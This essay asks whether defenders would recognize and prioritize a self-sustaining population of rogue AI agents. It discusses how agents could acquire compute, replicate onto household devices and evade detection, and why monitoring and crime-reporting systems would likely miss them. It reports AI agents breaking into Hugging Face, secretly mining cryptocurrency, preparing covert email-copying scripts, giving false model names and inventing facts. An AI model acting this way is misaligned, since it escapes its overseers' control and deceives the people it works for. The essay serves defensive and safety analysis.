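# Would a population of rogue AI agents be recognized and treated as a priority?

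## The assumption that rogue AI agents would get priority treatment

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account. It normally has an operator, the person or organization that deploys it and can stop it. A rogue agent acts outside what its developer or operator authorized. It may still be running on the developer's machines, where staff can in principle switch it off.

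A self-sustaining agent population would consist of AI agents that pay for or seize their own computing, copy themselves and keep running with no human operator in control. It would be a clear case of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is difficult or impossible. Many people use that phrase more loosely. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel on AI defined it in September 2026 as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell applies it to agents that took over part of OpenAI's computing that summer.

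Some forecasts of AI risk assume that a self-sustaining population of rogue agents would not last long because governments would hunt it as a national-security threat. This assumption treats two events, recognition and prioritization, as one. Recognition happens when someone able to act on it finds that a set of incidents comes from AI agents without an operator. Prioritization happens when a recognized problem is given people, money and legal powers ahead of other cases. Most of the debate about rogue agents concerns what happens after recognition.

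### Income, computing and accounts

Running a language model costs money, so agents with no operator to pay the bill need either an income or computing that someone else unknowingly pays for. They also need accounts with cloud companies, payment services and email hosts, and perhaps with an inference provider, a company that runs AI models on its own machines and sells access to the output. An inference provider can close the agents' account. Agents can avoid that risk by using an open-weight model, which anyone with enough hardware can run because its developer has published the parameters.

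In Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described how an agent might obtain computing power. The agent would contact a cloud provider and find a way to run on outside hardware, either by paying for the service or by running without the knowledge of the people who pay for it. The original developer could then no longer shut it down. "They can't unplug you," Aguirre said. The agent could then spread by hacking more hardware or by finding money such as Bitcoin.

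Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examined outright seizure in a study of 12 October 2026. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026), a Czech account of that work, describes five stages. A model finds a target on the network, gains the ability to run code on it, transfers its weights and supporting software, gets inference running on the new device, and tries to repeat the procedure from there. The researchers used fifteen cheap, unbranded Android TV boxes with 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory each. Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B was too big for one box and had to run across all fifteen. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B got inference ready on eight of the nine hardware classes tested. Its set-up success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when it passed notes from one generation to the next.

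Only one model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole cycle, and only against emulated devices whose debugging port required no authentication. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not publicly shown a replicator spreading by itself between real consumer devices. The available computing power is also modest. Anthropic estimates that a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a botnet built from similar devices, could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, but their combined output would be at most that of about forty Nvidia H100 chips, or five eight-chip servers.

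John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, had told Hürriyet Daily News in September that an AI takeover of the internet was unlikely anytime soon because the smart versions of current models need massive data centers. He said he would find the fear more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. The October study is partial evidence of that kind, but his point about hardware still holds because the real boxes could hold only small models. For now, a population running on household devices would consist of weak agents, which limits both the harm it could do and the attention it would attract.

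On 21 October, the security company Symantec described a criminal tool whose design is close to self-sustaining. An attacking agent had sent a complete set of instructions to a decoy that Symantec had set up to look like an unprotected AI service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reported that the instructions included about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The agent looks for exposed AI models and leaked access keys, uses them for its own reasoning at the victim's expense, and installs software that mines the cryptocurrency Monero. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quoted Symantec as saying that the design makes "each compromise capable of funding the next".

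The plan Symantec captured covers income, computing and accounts. But the honeypot never executed the tools, so Symantec did not observe a working population, and its report gives no count of successful break-ins. People had also written the instructions and set the goal. If they abandoned the agent and it kept running, a honeypot might receive exactly the same requests.

### Whether such a population exists

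The rogue agents in the best-known incidents of 2026 had operators. They included the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* noted in August that every incident reported by then had occurred while someone was testing models' hacking abilities. Some specialists doubt that even these agents should be called "rogue". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the Hugging Face break-in an example of negligence, and Vishal Misra of Columbia University said the agents did what their training had rewarded.

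*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 9 October 2026), an essay for general readers, separates four kinds of event. AI agents have broken into other people's systems and out of a test environment, but full escape and the infiltration of an organization from inside remain hypothetical. Disclosures later that autumn did not change this. In one, reported by Hindustan Times, OpenAI said on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email in secret but never ran them.

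By December 2026, no public report had confirmed a self-sustaining population of AI agents. The lack of reports is weaker evidence of absence than it would be for a new ransomware group, because a ransomware group has to announce itself to get paid. Agents that mined cryptocurrency on strangers' machines would have no reason to reveal themselves, and a report could confirm they existed only if someone recognized what they were, which is in doubt.

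### The argument from botnets

One reason to expect a short life for rogue agents comes from a comparison with botnets, networks of hijacked computers that someone controls from a distance. The argument has three steps:

1. Botnets often last for years, partly because defenders give them low priority.
2. Defenders would give rogue AI agents high priority.
3. The survival record of botnets therefore overstates how long rogue AI agents would survive.

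The comparison is natural, and both alarmed and calmer observers make it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in a September essay that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a "persistent botnet", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, judged the threat less novel than it seems.

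Step 1 attributes the persistence of botnets to low priority, but that is only one possible cause. Some of the boxes that Kimwolf exploited left the factory with the debugging port open, and according to Volný, the security journalist Brian Krebs has described millions of such boxes relaying other people's traffic without their owners' knowledge. Even an agency that made botnets a high priority would have to reach devices in people's homes. To the extent that botnets last because their machines are scattered among people who don't know they are infected, higher priority would shorten the botnets' lives by less than the argument requires.

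The larger gap is in step 2. Defenders assign priority to individual cases, which reach them as fraud complaints, traffic spikes or abuse reports, rather than to rogue AI in general. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) relays a second-hand account of one such case at a research team affiliated with Alibaba. The team saw a burst of security violations from its own training servers, with traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining, and at first treated it as a conventional security incident. It found only after looking deeper that its own agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. An outside victim would have started with much less information than this team, which owned the servers and had built the agent.

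So step 2 holds only for agents that someone has already recognized as rogue AI. Until that happens, a population's priority depends on its visible activity. If that activity looks like a botnet's, the record of past botnets is the right basis for estimating the population's survival, and the correction in step 3 does not apply.

Agents that caused very large harm, such as taking down a payment network, would get urgent attention whether or not anyone knew what they were. Amodei's scenario, with losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, is one such case. Recognition matters most when a population does modest damage in many places.

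### Four conditions in a row

For rogue agents to get the priority treatment that the argument assumes, someone has to detect their activity and recognize it as the work of AI agents, although its first classification will probably be something ordinary, such as fraud, spam, intrusion or outage. Someone also has to find that the agents have no operator, which is a problem of attribution, or establishing which person, organization or system is behind an act. The case also has to get through triage, where staff sort incoming cases by urgency and decide which to work on, before someone escalates it from police or a company security team to a body with more authority.

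Write D for detection, A for classing the activity as AI, N for finding no operator and E for escalation. The chance that all four happen is

P(D) × P(A given D) × P(N given D and A) × P(E given D, A and N).

If, to use invented numbers, detection has a 0.9 chance of success, the next two steps 0.5 each, and escalation 0.6, then the chance that all four succeed is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.135, or about one in seven. The chain usually fails even though each step is at least as likely to succeed as to fail.

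The 13.5% figure is misleading on its own, because the formula is exact only when each number is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones succeeded, and people tend to estimate the steps separately. The same facts can raise or lower the chances at several steps. For example, a population that leaves its prompts in a victim's logs is easier to class as AI, trace and explain to an agency. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all populations are conspicuous, with chances of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 at the four steps, and half are quiet, with chances of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The average chances are still 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. But the conspicuous populations complete all four steps 73% of the time and the quiet ones about 0.2% of the time, so the overall chance is 37%, not 13.5%.

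A population that keeps running keeps causing incidents, and each one gives someone another chance to work out what is going on. Ten independent tries at 0.135 give a 77% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.865¹⁰). In the mixed example, ten tries make it almost certain that someone recognizes and escalates a conspicuous population, but a quiet one still has only about a 2% chance of being caught, and the overall figure is 51%. Correlation therefore raises the chance of success on the first incident but lowers it over many. In the mixed example, governments deal with clumsy rogue agents fairly quickly and hardly ever learn of the careful ones. The example ignores learning, which would help because investigators would know what to look for after the first confirmed case.

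Public attention to AI is another influence the steps share. In November 2026, a run of outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that a technology contact suspected "SI", or superintelligence, though Mullin was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reported that investigations pointed to technical causes, including a router installation and a software bug. A cabinet member's willingness to air the AI explanation on so little evidence is a reason to put the second number above 50%, but also a reason to worry about the fourth, since a true report would have to compete with many false ones.

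### Who expects what

Online forum debates about AI risk contain the most direct statement of the view that defenders would suppress rogue agents once they noticed them, though the posts are individual opinion. One contributor argued that the more work such agents do, the easier they are to detect and shut down, and that blocking their payments for computing would be relatively easy even if stopping their crimes was not. He added that governments able to agree on a major slowdown of AI development could also agree to put pressure on rogue agents.

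Academic sceptics have a similar expectation for different reasons. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Misra argued that the internet's varied equipment and lack of a central switch protect it, and Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas said that even criminals don't have dedicated computing for long enough to pose a takeover danger. Both were discussing a takeover of the whole internet. A population of rogue agents can persist while controlling far less than that, and the lack of a central switch would make it harder for defenders to remove.

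On the other side, Aguirre's scenario ends with nobody able to turn the agents off. A forum contributor argued in more detail that agents of roughly human ability might be hard to eliminate even with a concerted worldwide effort. He said that anyone can buy or rent many untracked graphics processors with minimal identity checks, that the agents could recruit people to take delivery of hardware, and that they could work as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security practices. Another participant reported having just rented three servers with eight H100s each without any identity check. But the first contributor did not expect rogue agents to hold even 5% of the world's processors, and did not think that these skills alone would let them take over.

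Thickstun is closer to this camp than his scepticism suggests. He said that if models could replicate on other systems, people would be shutting down copies here and there while others appeared in Russia, out of reach. He and Aguirre differ mainly over whether agents can get the hardware. The forum argument about a concerted effort rests on the assumption that people would recognize the agents, since they would not mount such an effort against something they had dismissed as spam.

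Another forum writer asked which agency is responsible for shutting down a rogue AI and found surprisingly little earlier discussion. He guessed that the best candidate was a cybercrime unit within the US Department of Defense. He thought the UK's AI Security Institute was more alert to the problem but poorly equipped to chase agents across borders, and he proposed that whichever agency takes the job should practice it in drills. These are one person's impressions and don't establish what any agency is legally mandated to do. A reply agreed that cybercrime units must be part of the answer, but raised the case of a rogue AI that earns its money lawfully, from freelance work or a software subscription business. Cybercrime units would have little to work with in that case because there would be no crime to report.

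## What such agents would leave visible, and who could see it

An AI agent that rents computing power, holds accounts and writes to strangers creates records with every company and person it deals with. They keep those records for billing or security, and few of them have any reason to ask whether a customer is a person. So detection, the first of the four conditions, is likely in the weak sense that somebody's log will contain the activity. It is much less likely that whoever reads the log will consider that an AI agent might be responsible.

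*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) examines how much of this an outsider could see. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 14 practitioners, including security engineers, open-source investigators and AI safety researchers. It focuses mainly on open-source intelligence, the analysis of information that anyone can obtain without secret access or legal powers.

Agent deployments can be divided into four types. A company can run an agent in its own cloud environment, or a software vendor can build one into a product that it sells to many clients. A hybrid agent acts on a local machine but relies on a model in the cloud for its reasoning, while a fully local agent acts and reasons on hardware its owner controls. In the company and vendor arrangements, someone can stop the agent, so a self-sustaining population would normally resemble the hybrid or fully local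 type. A hybrid agent contacts an inference provider at every step, while outsiders see almost nothing of a fully local agent until it affects someone. An agent that runs an open-weight model on rented servers is in between, because the cloud company can see it but no inference provider can.

### Who holds which record

An agent that uses a commercial model sends a request to the inference provider each time it decides its next step. The provider has the account details, the payment method, the time of each request and usually the text, although some providers let business customers turn off text logging. Because all its customers use AI, the provider would have to find the accounts that no person controls any longer, and an individual request doesn't show that. Internet carriers can see only that a machine connects to the provider, how often, and how much data it sends. UK law requires internet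 companies to keep a year of records, and Bollinger and colleagues suggest testing whether anonymized analysis of such records could identify AI-related traffic.

The owner of a machine has the records of how it is used. A cloud company knows who rented a server, how they paid and how heavily they use it. One cybersecurity director told the researchers that a frontier-capable system needs at least eight to sixteen graphics processors, and that some configurations need seventy-two or more. A cloud company would notice a rental that large but would mainly see it as a good sale, because AI start-ups rent the same machines for the same purpose.

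If agents hijack computing power instead, the victim has the evidence, in the form of an unexplained cloud bill or a slow device. A company would probably investigate the bill as theft or cryptocurrency mining, and the owner of an infected television box may never notice anything. One interviewee expected a rogue agent to repair the security hole it had entered through, to keep other intruders out. Botnet malware has long shut rivals out of the machines it infects, so such a repair would not by itself distinguish an AI agent, although Bollinger and colleagues think this sign has no direct analogue in human behavior.

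Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges hold the payment records. They monitor payments to catch fraud and money laundering, and their identity checks confirm that an account holder exists, but not that this person is making the payments. There is little evidence on this kind of trace. Bollinger and colleagues list odd billing patterns and cryptocurrency flows as leads, but they found little literature on what agents can do with money and left the subject for later research. One of their interviewees warned that analysts tend to overestimate what blockchain records reveal about a particular agent.

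Email hosts, marketplaces and social networks hold the accounts and identities that such agents would use. Many platforms look for automated accounts, so they are better placed than banks to notice them, but automation is common and mostly permitted. An investigator told the researchers that a person with no history online, not even in leaked databases, is now "suspicious in itself", but that description also fits people who guard their privacy. Even on a social network marketed as being for AI agents only, later analysis suggested that people ran or directed a significant share of the accounts.

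Messages to victims and traces of break-ins stay with the victim, the victim's security company, and the police if someone files a report. These records are the most likely to contain text that the agent wrote. But a practitioner told the researchers that security operations centers, the teams that watch over company networks, do not record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this makes no difference to stopping the attack. A security team can therefore have good evidence of an AI agent and handle the intrusion competently without recording that an agent was involved.

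Code repositories such as GitHub are the only large record that anyone can search. Interviewees cited an agent that worked on such a platform for 56 hours without a break, which no human could do. One of them expected these repositories to become less useful as a source, because programmers increasingly keep AI-modified code to themselves when they don't trust it enough to put their names on it.

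### How the June 2026 study rates the traces

Bollinger and colleagues reduced their material to twelve traces. They rated each for feasibility (how reliably an analyst could detect it with current open-source methods) and value (how much it would reveal). They also matched each trace to two scenarios. In one, an agent has escaped its developer and gathers resources. In the other, an agent authorized by an institution drifts away from what the institution wants.

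| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users report disobedient or manipulative AI | High | High | Both |
| Output far more thorough or skilled than the task needs | High | High | Both |
| Network traffic to inference providers | Medium | High | Escaped |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High | Authorized |
| Unexpected outside connections or copying between machines | Low; high with regulatory access | High | Escaped |
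| Procurement records, budgets and official filings | High | Medium | Authorized |
| Public code repositories and leaked keys | High | Medium | Both |
| AI incident databases | High | Medium | Both |
| Security record of software vendors | Medium | Medium | Authorized |
| Habits in how agents set up domains and servers | Medium | Medium | Escaped |
| Odd chains of decisions | Medium | Medium | Escaped |
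| Continuous or inhumanly fast activity | Medium | Low | Both |

Three of the twelve traces concern only authorized agents inside institutions and would not help find a self-sustaining population. Public transcripts, the top-rated trace, would also be of little help. They usually become public because a user posts a conversation with an agent, and agents without an operator have no such user. People who received messages from the agents could still post them, but they would first have to suspect that the sender was a machine.

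The high rating for output rests on interviews with three experts, who all considered it the most reliable sign. A human attacker has limited time and does the minimum. One interviewee gave the example of a person who disguises a single function in a program and renames a few variables, while an agent might disguise the entire codebase. An agent might also use the skill of a state intelligence service on a trivial target. Human criminals usually buy passwords or tools from one another, which leaves a trail on criminal marketplaces. An agent that did every step itself would leave no trail there.

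These signs distinguish AI labor from human labor better than they distinguish an unattended agent from one with an operator. An agent that a criminal started and left running overnight would show the same excessive thoroughness. The mismatch between skill and target would also be a poor way to detect weak agents, such as the small models that Anthropic's researchers ran on household devices, because those agents would not have exceptional skill.

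Provider traffic scores well because the most capable models need hardware that few companies operate, so an agent that depends on them has to reach those companies' machines over the network. The cybersecurity director called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The method gets only a medium mark for feasibility because software developers send the same kind of traffic all day, so only unusual volume or timing stands out. Bollinger and colleagues present it as open to people without privileged access, which seems optimistic, since a carrier or a host can see which addresses a given machine contacts but a private researcher mostly can't. The method also misses agents that run an open-weight model on their own or hijacked machines, and if an agent uses stolen access keys, the traffic appears under a legitimate customer's name.

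Timing did poorly because all three experts distrusted it. Attackers and defenders have competed over timing for years, since software that acts at perfectly regular intervals is easy to detect and attackers learned to vary the intervals. One expert also argued that there may often be no unusual timing to find, because an agent that breaks a long job into ordinary steps can have ordinary timing without trying to disguise it.

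One software engineer in the study did not accept its premise. The engineer thought it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people who use the same devices and accounts, and recommended applying the security measures that already exist for human intruders. Those measures would often be enough to stop the harm, but nobody would learn that the intruder was an AI agent.

Bollinger and colleagues did not validate their ratings on real incidents, because no one had confirmed a case of the kind they wanted to detect. They describe their twelve-week study as exploratory. In the weeks after it appeared, several frontier models broke out of their permitted boundaries. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, places those incidents at Level 2 on the institute's scale of loss of control. It uses reports from the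 AI developers, the UK's AI Security Institute and one victim, Hugging Face, all of which had direct access to internal records. That fits the conclusion of Bollinger and colleagues that open sources can supplement such records but can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

### What observers have counted so far

The largest running count of AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the user did not set, comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The Observatory searches publicly shared conversations with AI systems for signs of scheming (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, *Scheming in the wild*, 2026). In more than 183,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026, it found 698 credible incidents. The monthly number was 4.9 times as high at the end of that period as at the beginning.

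The count has since risen further. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the Observatory, which is funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute, recorded over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June number. 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives a July figure of 306, which implies about 158 in June, and a total of 1,664 by August.

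The Observatory includes any case with clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behavior, Eastern Eye reports, such as a system that lies to its user or gets around a requirement for human approval, so its totals are not counts of rogue agents at large. Common Dreams described the deceptions in the earlier batch as largely "low-stakes". In nearly every such case a user was present to make the transcript, so the method would miss most of what agents without an operator did. Part of the rise may also reflect more people using agents and posting about them. Incident databases, by contrast, depend on someone else publishing first. The AI Incident Database relies on media reports and therefore probably undercounts, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*.

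Honeypots give more direct evidence because they record what an attacker does whether or not anyone complains. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) set up deliberately vulnerable servers, planted written instructions that a language model might obey and an ordinary script would ignore, and timed the responses. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and identified eight potential AI agents. One agent can make many attempts, so the two figures don't give AI's share of all attackers, but agents were plainly rare. The count dates from 2024, when models were far weaker, so it is a baseline rather than an estimate for today.

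The technique has also become less effective. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, November 2026) found that planted instructions are unreliable against frontier models such as Claude Opus 5 and alert the attacking agent to the trap. The researchers built decoys that don't rely on them. One imitates a server that hands out passwords and keys for electrical substations. To get them, the agent has to state which model it runs on and justify the request in writing, as an employee of a well-run company would.

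Agents often give a false model name, usually that of an older model. One agent running on Grok 4.6 opened 123 connections under 69 different spellings of model names and gave its true name once. The researchers take the first name that has the right form and is not on a list of common false ones. This identified the model correctly in 89% of runs. When it fails, they compare short letter sequences in the agent's writing with samples from known models. Together, the two methods identified the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time. The researchers also identified the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, from four candidates in 92% of runs. One clue is how long the harness waits before it cancels a stalled request.

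These results come from staged attacks, so they show how well the method works but not how many agents are out there. Identifying the model also doesn't show whether anyone is in charge, since a criminal and a self-sustaining population of agents could use the same model in the same harness. The method would mainly help recognition by showing that break-ins at different victims came from the same setup, which would help someone connect the reports.

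Ordinary websites could do something similar. Pasquini and colleagues cite a study by Lugoloobi and others that used the actions and timings a website records to identify which of 14 models was behind a browsing agent. Those agents were doing harmless tasks. A site that applied the method to all its visitors could count its agent traffic by model, but the counts would combine shopping assistants and research tools with any agents that no longer had an operator.

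### Rare targets among lawful agents

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million online accounts belong to AI agents and that 1,000 of them have no operator. An extraordinarily good test might flag 99% of the accounts without an operator and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the others. It would then correctly flag 990 accounts and wrongly flag about 10,000, so only about 9% of its roughly 11,000 alerts would be right.

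Catching more of the real cases barely helps, because the false alarms come from the large number of lawful agents. Even if the test missed no rogue agents, only about 9% of its alerts would be right. For half of them to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall tenfold, to about 0.01%. A second test on the flagged accounts could achieve the same result if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. In practice the two tests would probably share mistakes, because a lawful agent whose owner set it up and forgot about it would look unattended on almost any test.

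Lawful agents also share the features that investigators would want to use to identify rogue ones. Both run at night, pay by the month, call the same models and open accounts in bulk. As more businesses use lawful agents, behavior that would have seemed odd in 2024 becomes normal, and the remaining differences shrink. Even without this complication, abnormal behavior is hard to detect. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that his field had spent years trying to flag it automatically and "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written descriptions of known threats had worked better, but nobody can write one for a self-sustaining population before finding the first example.

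Alerts are more reliable when the search covers places lawful agents seldom go. Suppose that victims have complained about 10,000 of the 10 million accounts, and that 500 of these have no operator. The same test now produces 495 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so 98% are right. This is mostly because the complaints have raised the share of accounts without an operator from one in 10,000 to one in 20. A honeypot has a similar advantage, because few lawful agents have a reason to try to break into a decoy. But a search based on complaints misses the other 500 accounts without an operator, which have given nobody a reason to complain.

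### Agents that earn money by lawful work

Agents that support themselves by selling software, doing freelance work or finding security flaws for a reward could belong to this second group. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might generate 5 million tokens of text a day, at a cost of about $75. That is about $27,000 a year, which a freelance programmer could earn. In their scenario about an escaped agent, the agent pays for part of its computing with rewards for reporting security flaws.

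The closest real test in their study is by the CRUX project, which includes Princeton University and the UK's AI Security Institute. Its researchers asked an agent to develop an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent did so for about $1,000, with one human intervention that turned out to be unnecessary. Partway through, it reorganized its work without prompting and cut its running costs to a tenth. In another instance, the agent invented a telephone number instead of asking its operators for the real one, and they found out only when they read the logs afterwards.

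CRUX shows that an agent can get an application through a commercial approval process, but not that it can earn enough to support itself. The researchers chose the task and paid for it, and publishing an application is much easier than finding buyers. The invented telephone number is still informative, because the researchers discovered it from logs that a marketplace or a customer would not have.

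If such a business did succeed, its customers would receive what they paid for, the marketplace would collect its commission, and the cloud company would collect its monthly fee, so none of them would see anything unusual. The business would still leave three of the traces in the June study: traffic to inference providers, habits in setting up servers, and continuous activity, which the study gives a low value because agents can easily imitate human timing. The signs that depend on an attack would be missing, as would the complaints that made the search manageable in the example.

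Lawful work leaves a longer paper trail than theft. It produces invoices, tax obligations and a named account holder, and the name would have to be a real person's or false. Companies repeat identity checks, customers ask for phone calls, and tax offices send letters that need a reply. Each of these gives someone a chance to notice that no human is behind the account. That person is more likely to work in compliance than in security, and on finding a false identity would have good reason to close the account as ordinary fraud.

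## How single incidents would be filed, and when they would be joined into one case

Suppose that an agent without an operator breaks into a packaging supplier's mailbox, reads the correspondence and sends one of the supplier's customers an invoice with new bank details. The customer pays. A few weeks later the supplier asks for its money, and the customer's accounts department discovers that the payment went to someone else.

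The customer calls its bank and gives the amount, the date and the receiving account so that staff can try to recall the transfer. In the United States, the customer would then file a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes reports of online crime nationwide. The complaint would count as "business email compromise". The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) defines this as a scam on people or businesses that often pay by wire transfer, in which fraudsters misuse email accounts or other channels to obtain unauthorized payments. If the money might still be in the receiving account, IC3's Recovery Asset Team would ask the bank there to freeze it. Staff at IC3 and both banks can do this work well without asking whether a human wrote the invoice.

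In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the customer would go to Report Fraud, which replaced Action Fraud in December 2025. The City of London Police, the national lead force for fraud, describes Report Fraud as a single platform for reporting, triage and intelligence on both fraud and cybercrime. If the fraud took place on an online marketplace, the marketplace might close the seller's account and refund the customer, and the police might never hear of it.

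### What the categories record

IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives the 2024 total as 859,532, so complaints rose by 17% in a year. In 2025, 34,673 people reported investment fraud alone to the UK service, with losses of £879.8 million, according to Police Professional's *Rising cost of investment fraud revealed* (2026).

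Each IC3 complaint can have only one crime type. The types describe what happened to the victim, such as extortion, identity theft or a data breach, and none describes what kind of actor did it. A self-sustaining agent population that sent fake invoices, paid for servers with stolen cards and mined cryptocurrency on hijacked devices would appear under at least three types.

The FBI records references to AI only as a "descriptor", a tracking tag that becomes available after someone has chosen a crime type. In 2025, 22,364 complaints carried the tag, with losses of $893 million. The table shows how often it appeared under some of the crime types that rogue agents' actions might be filed under.

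| Crime type | Complaints in 2025 | With a reference to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Malware | 893 | 42 | 4.7% |
| Botnet | 715 | 12 | 1.7% |
| Data breach | 3,963 | 60 | 1.5% |
| Credit card and check fraud | 18,774 | 139 | 0.7% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |

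The tag applies to any complaint that mentions AI, whether it concerns a fake investment in an AI company or a cloned voice. The FBI's examples all involve people using AI as a tool, and no tag exists for an attack that nobody was directing. The UK figures also depend on what victims notice. In *City of London Police issues inaugural Report Fraud Annual Assessment*, Sims describes a count of reports in which victims identified AI as a factor.

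Victims of a fake invoice usually can't tell how the sender wrote it. In investment fraud, complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses, and the FBI takes this gap as proof that many victims don't realize AI was involved. The gap could also mean that most of these scams made little use of AI, and the complaint data can't show which explanation is right.

About 240,000 of the million complaints (24%) do not appear under any published crime type. Among complaints that refer to AI, about 8,900 (40%) do not. Some may be too vague to classify, and others may not describe a crime. A report from someone who suspected a rogue agent but had lost no money could easily be among these unlisted complaints.

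Most complaints probably keep the label they get in the first few days, because nobody examines them closely enough to change it. The FBI's headline figures don't include the share of complaints that lead to an investigation, but they do show how often its Recovery Asset Team tries to save the money. In 2025 the team acted on 3,900 incidents, about one for every 260 complaints, and froze 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake. This isn't an investigation rate, since the team can freeze a payment without anyone looking for the thief, and one investigation can cover hundreds of complaints. The UK service also picks out serious and complex cases for specialist investigation, and the City of London Police say reports are also used to support victims and better understand emerging threats.

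### Two cases in which the first label misled

The Alibaba-affiliated team whose agent mined cryptocurrency describes the incident in *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical paper on its ROME model. The paper confirms the second-hand account and adds how the team corrected its mistake. When Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the first violations, the team considered two conventional explanations: badly configured limits on outgoing traffic or an outside intruder.

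The violations then recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall alert times with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic occurred during episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the model started those actions itself, although no task called for them.

The team's first label was reasonable, and they dropped it because the incident kept recurring and the same people held both sets of records. If an agent were running on rented servers, different companies could hold the two sets, and nobody could compare them unless one company asked the other for data. The paper gives no dates for the episode, so it's unclear how long the wrong label lasted.

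PromptLock is an example of the opposite mistake. Observers correctly identified AI, but many took a research project for a criminal threat. On 27 August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, a new kind of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). It used a freely available language model to write its attack scripts on the spot and to decide whether to copy or encrypt files. CyberScoop reported that ESET knew nothing about PromptLock's origin except that a user in the United States had uploaded it.

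The uploaders were researchers at New York University. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* traced the confusion to a prototype they had uploaded to VirusTotal, a Google site where people scan suspicious files. ESET learned this two days after its announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*.

ESET read PromptLock's code correctly. The company called it a proof of concept from the start, and in Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) its researchers stood by their description of the samples as the first known AI-powered ransomware. But they couldn't tell from the code who had written it or why, and they found out only because NYU's researchers contacted them. A self-sustaining population of rogue agents would have no author ready to contact investigators.

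Some registers do sort events by whether AI was involved. The OECD's incident monitor included PromptLock, in *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), because the ransomware explicitly involved a language model, even though it had harmed nobody. But the monitor and the AI Incident Database both work from press articles, so the fake invoice would never reach either one.

### ARTEX and the assumption of a human attacker

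By late 2026 the FBI was dealing with intrusions in which AI agents clearly did much of the work. On 13 November it published an alert about ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into a system with its owner's permission. A user describes a goal in ordinary language and ARTEX's agents turn it into commands, using a model the user connects. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), attackers mostly used DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, and some intrusions took under three hours from first targeting to privileged access.

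The FBI attributed the campaigns to "malicious cyber actors" who used ARTEX as a tool, with good reason in several cases. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organizations, most of them carried out with ARTEX. Microsoft attributed another campaign to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China, and the security company CrowdStrike attributed a third campaign to Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group. Investigators recognized a common method from the shared tool, then attributed the incidents to separate groups of people.

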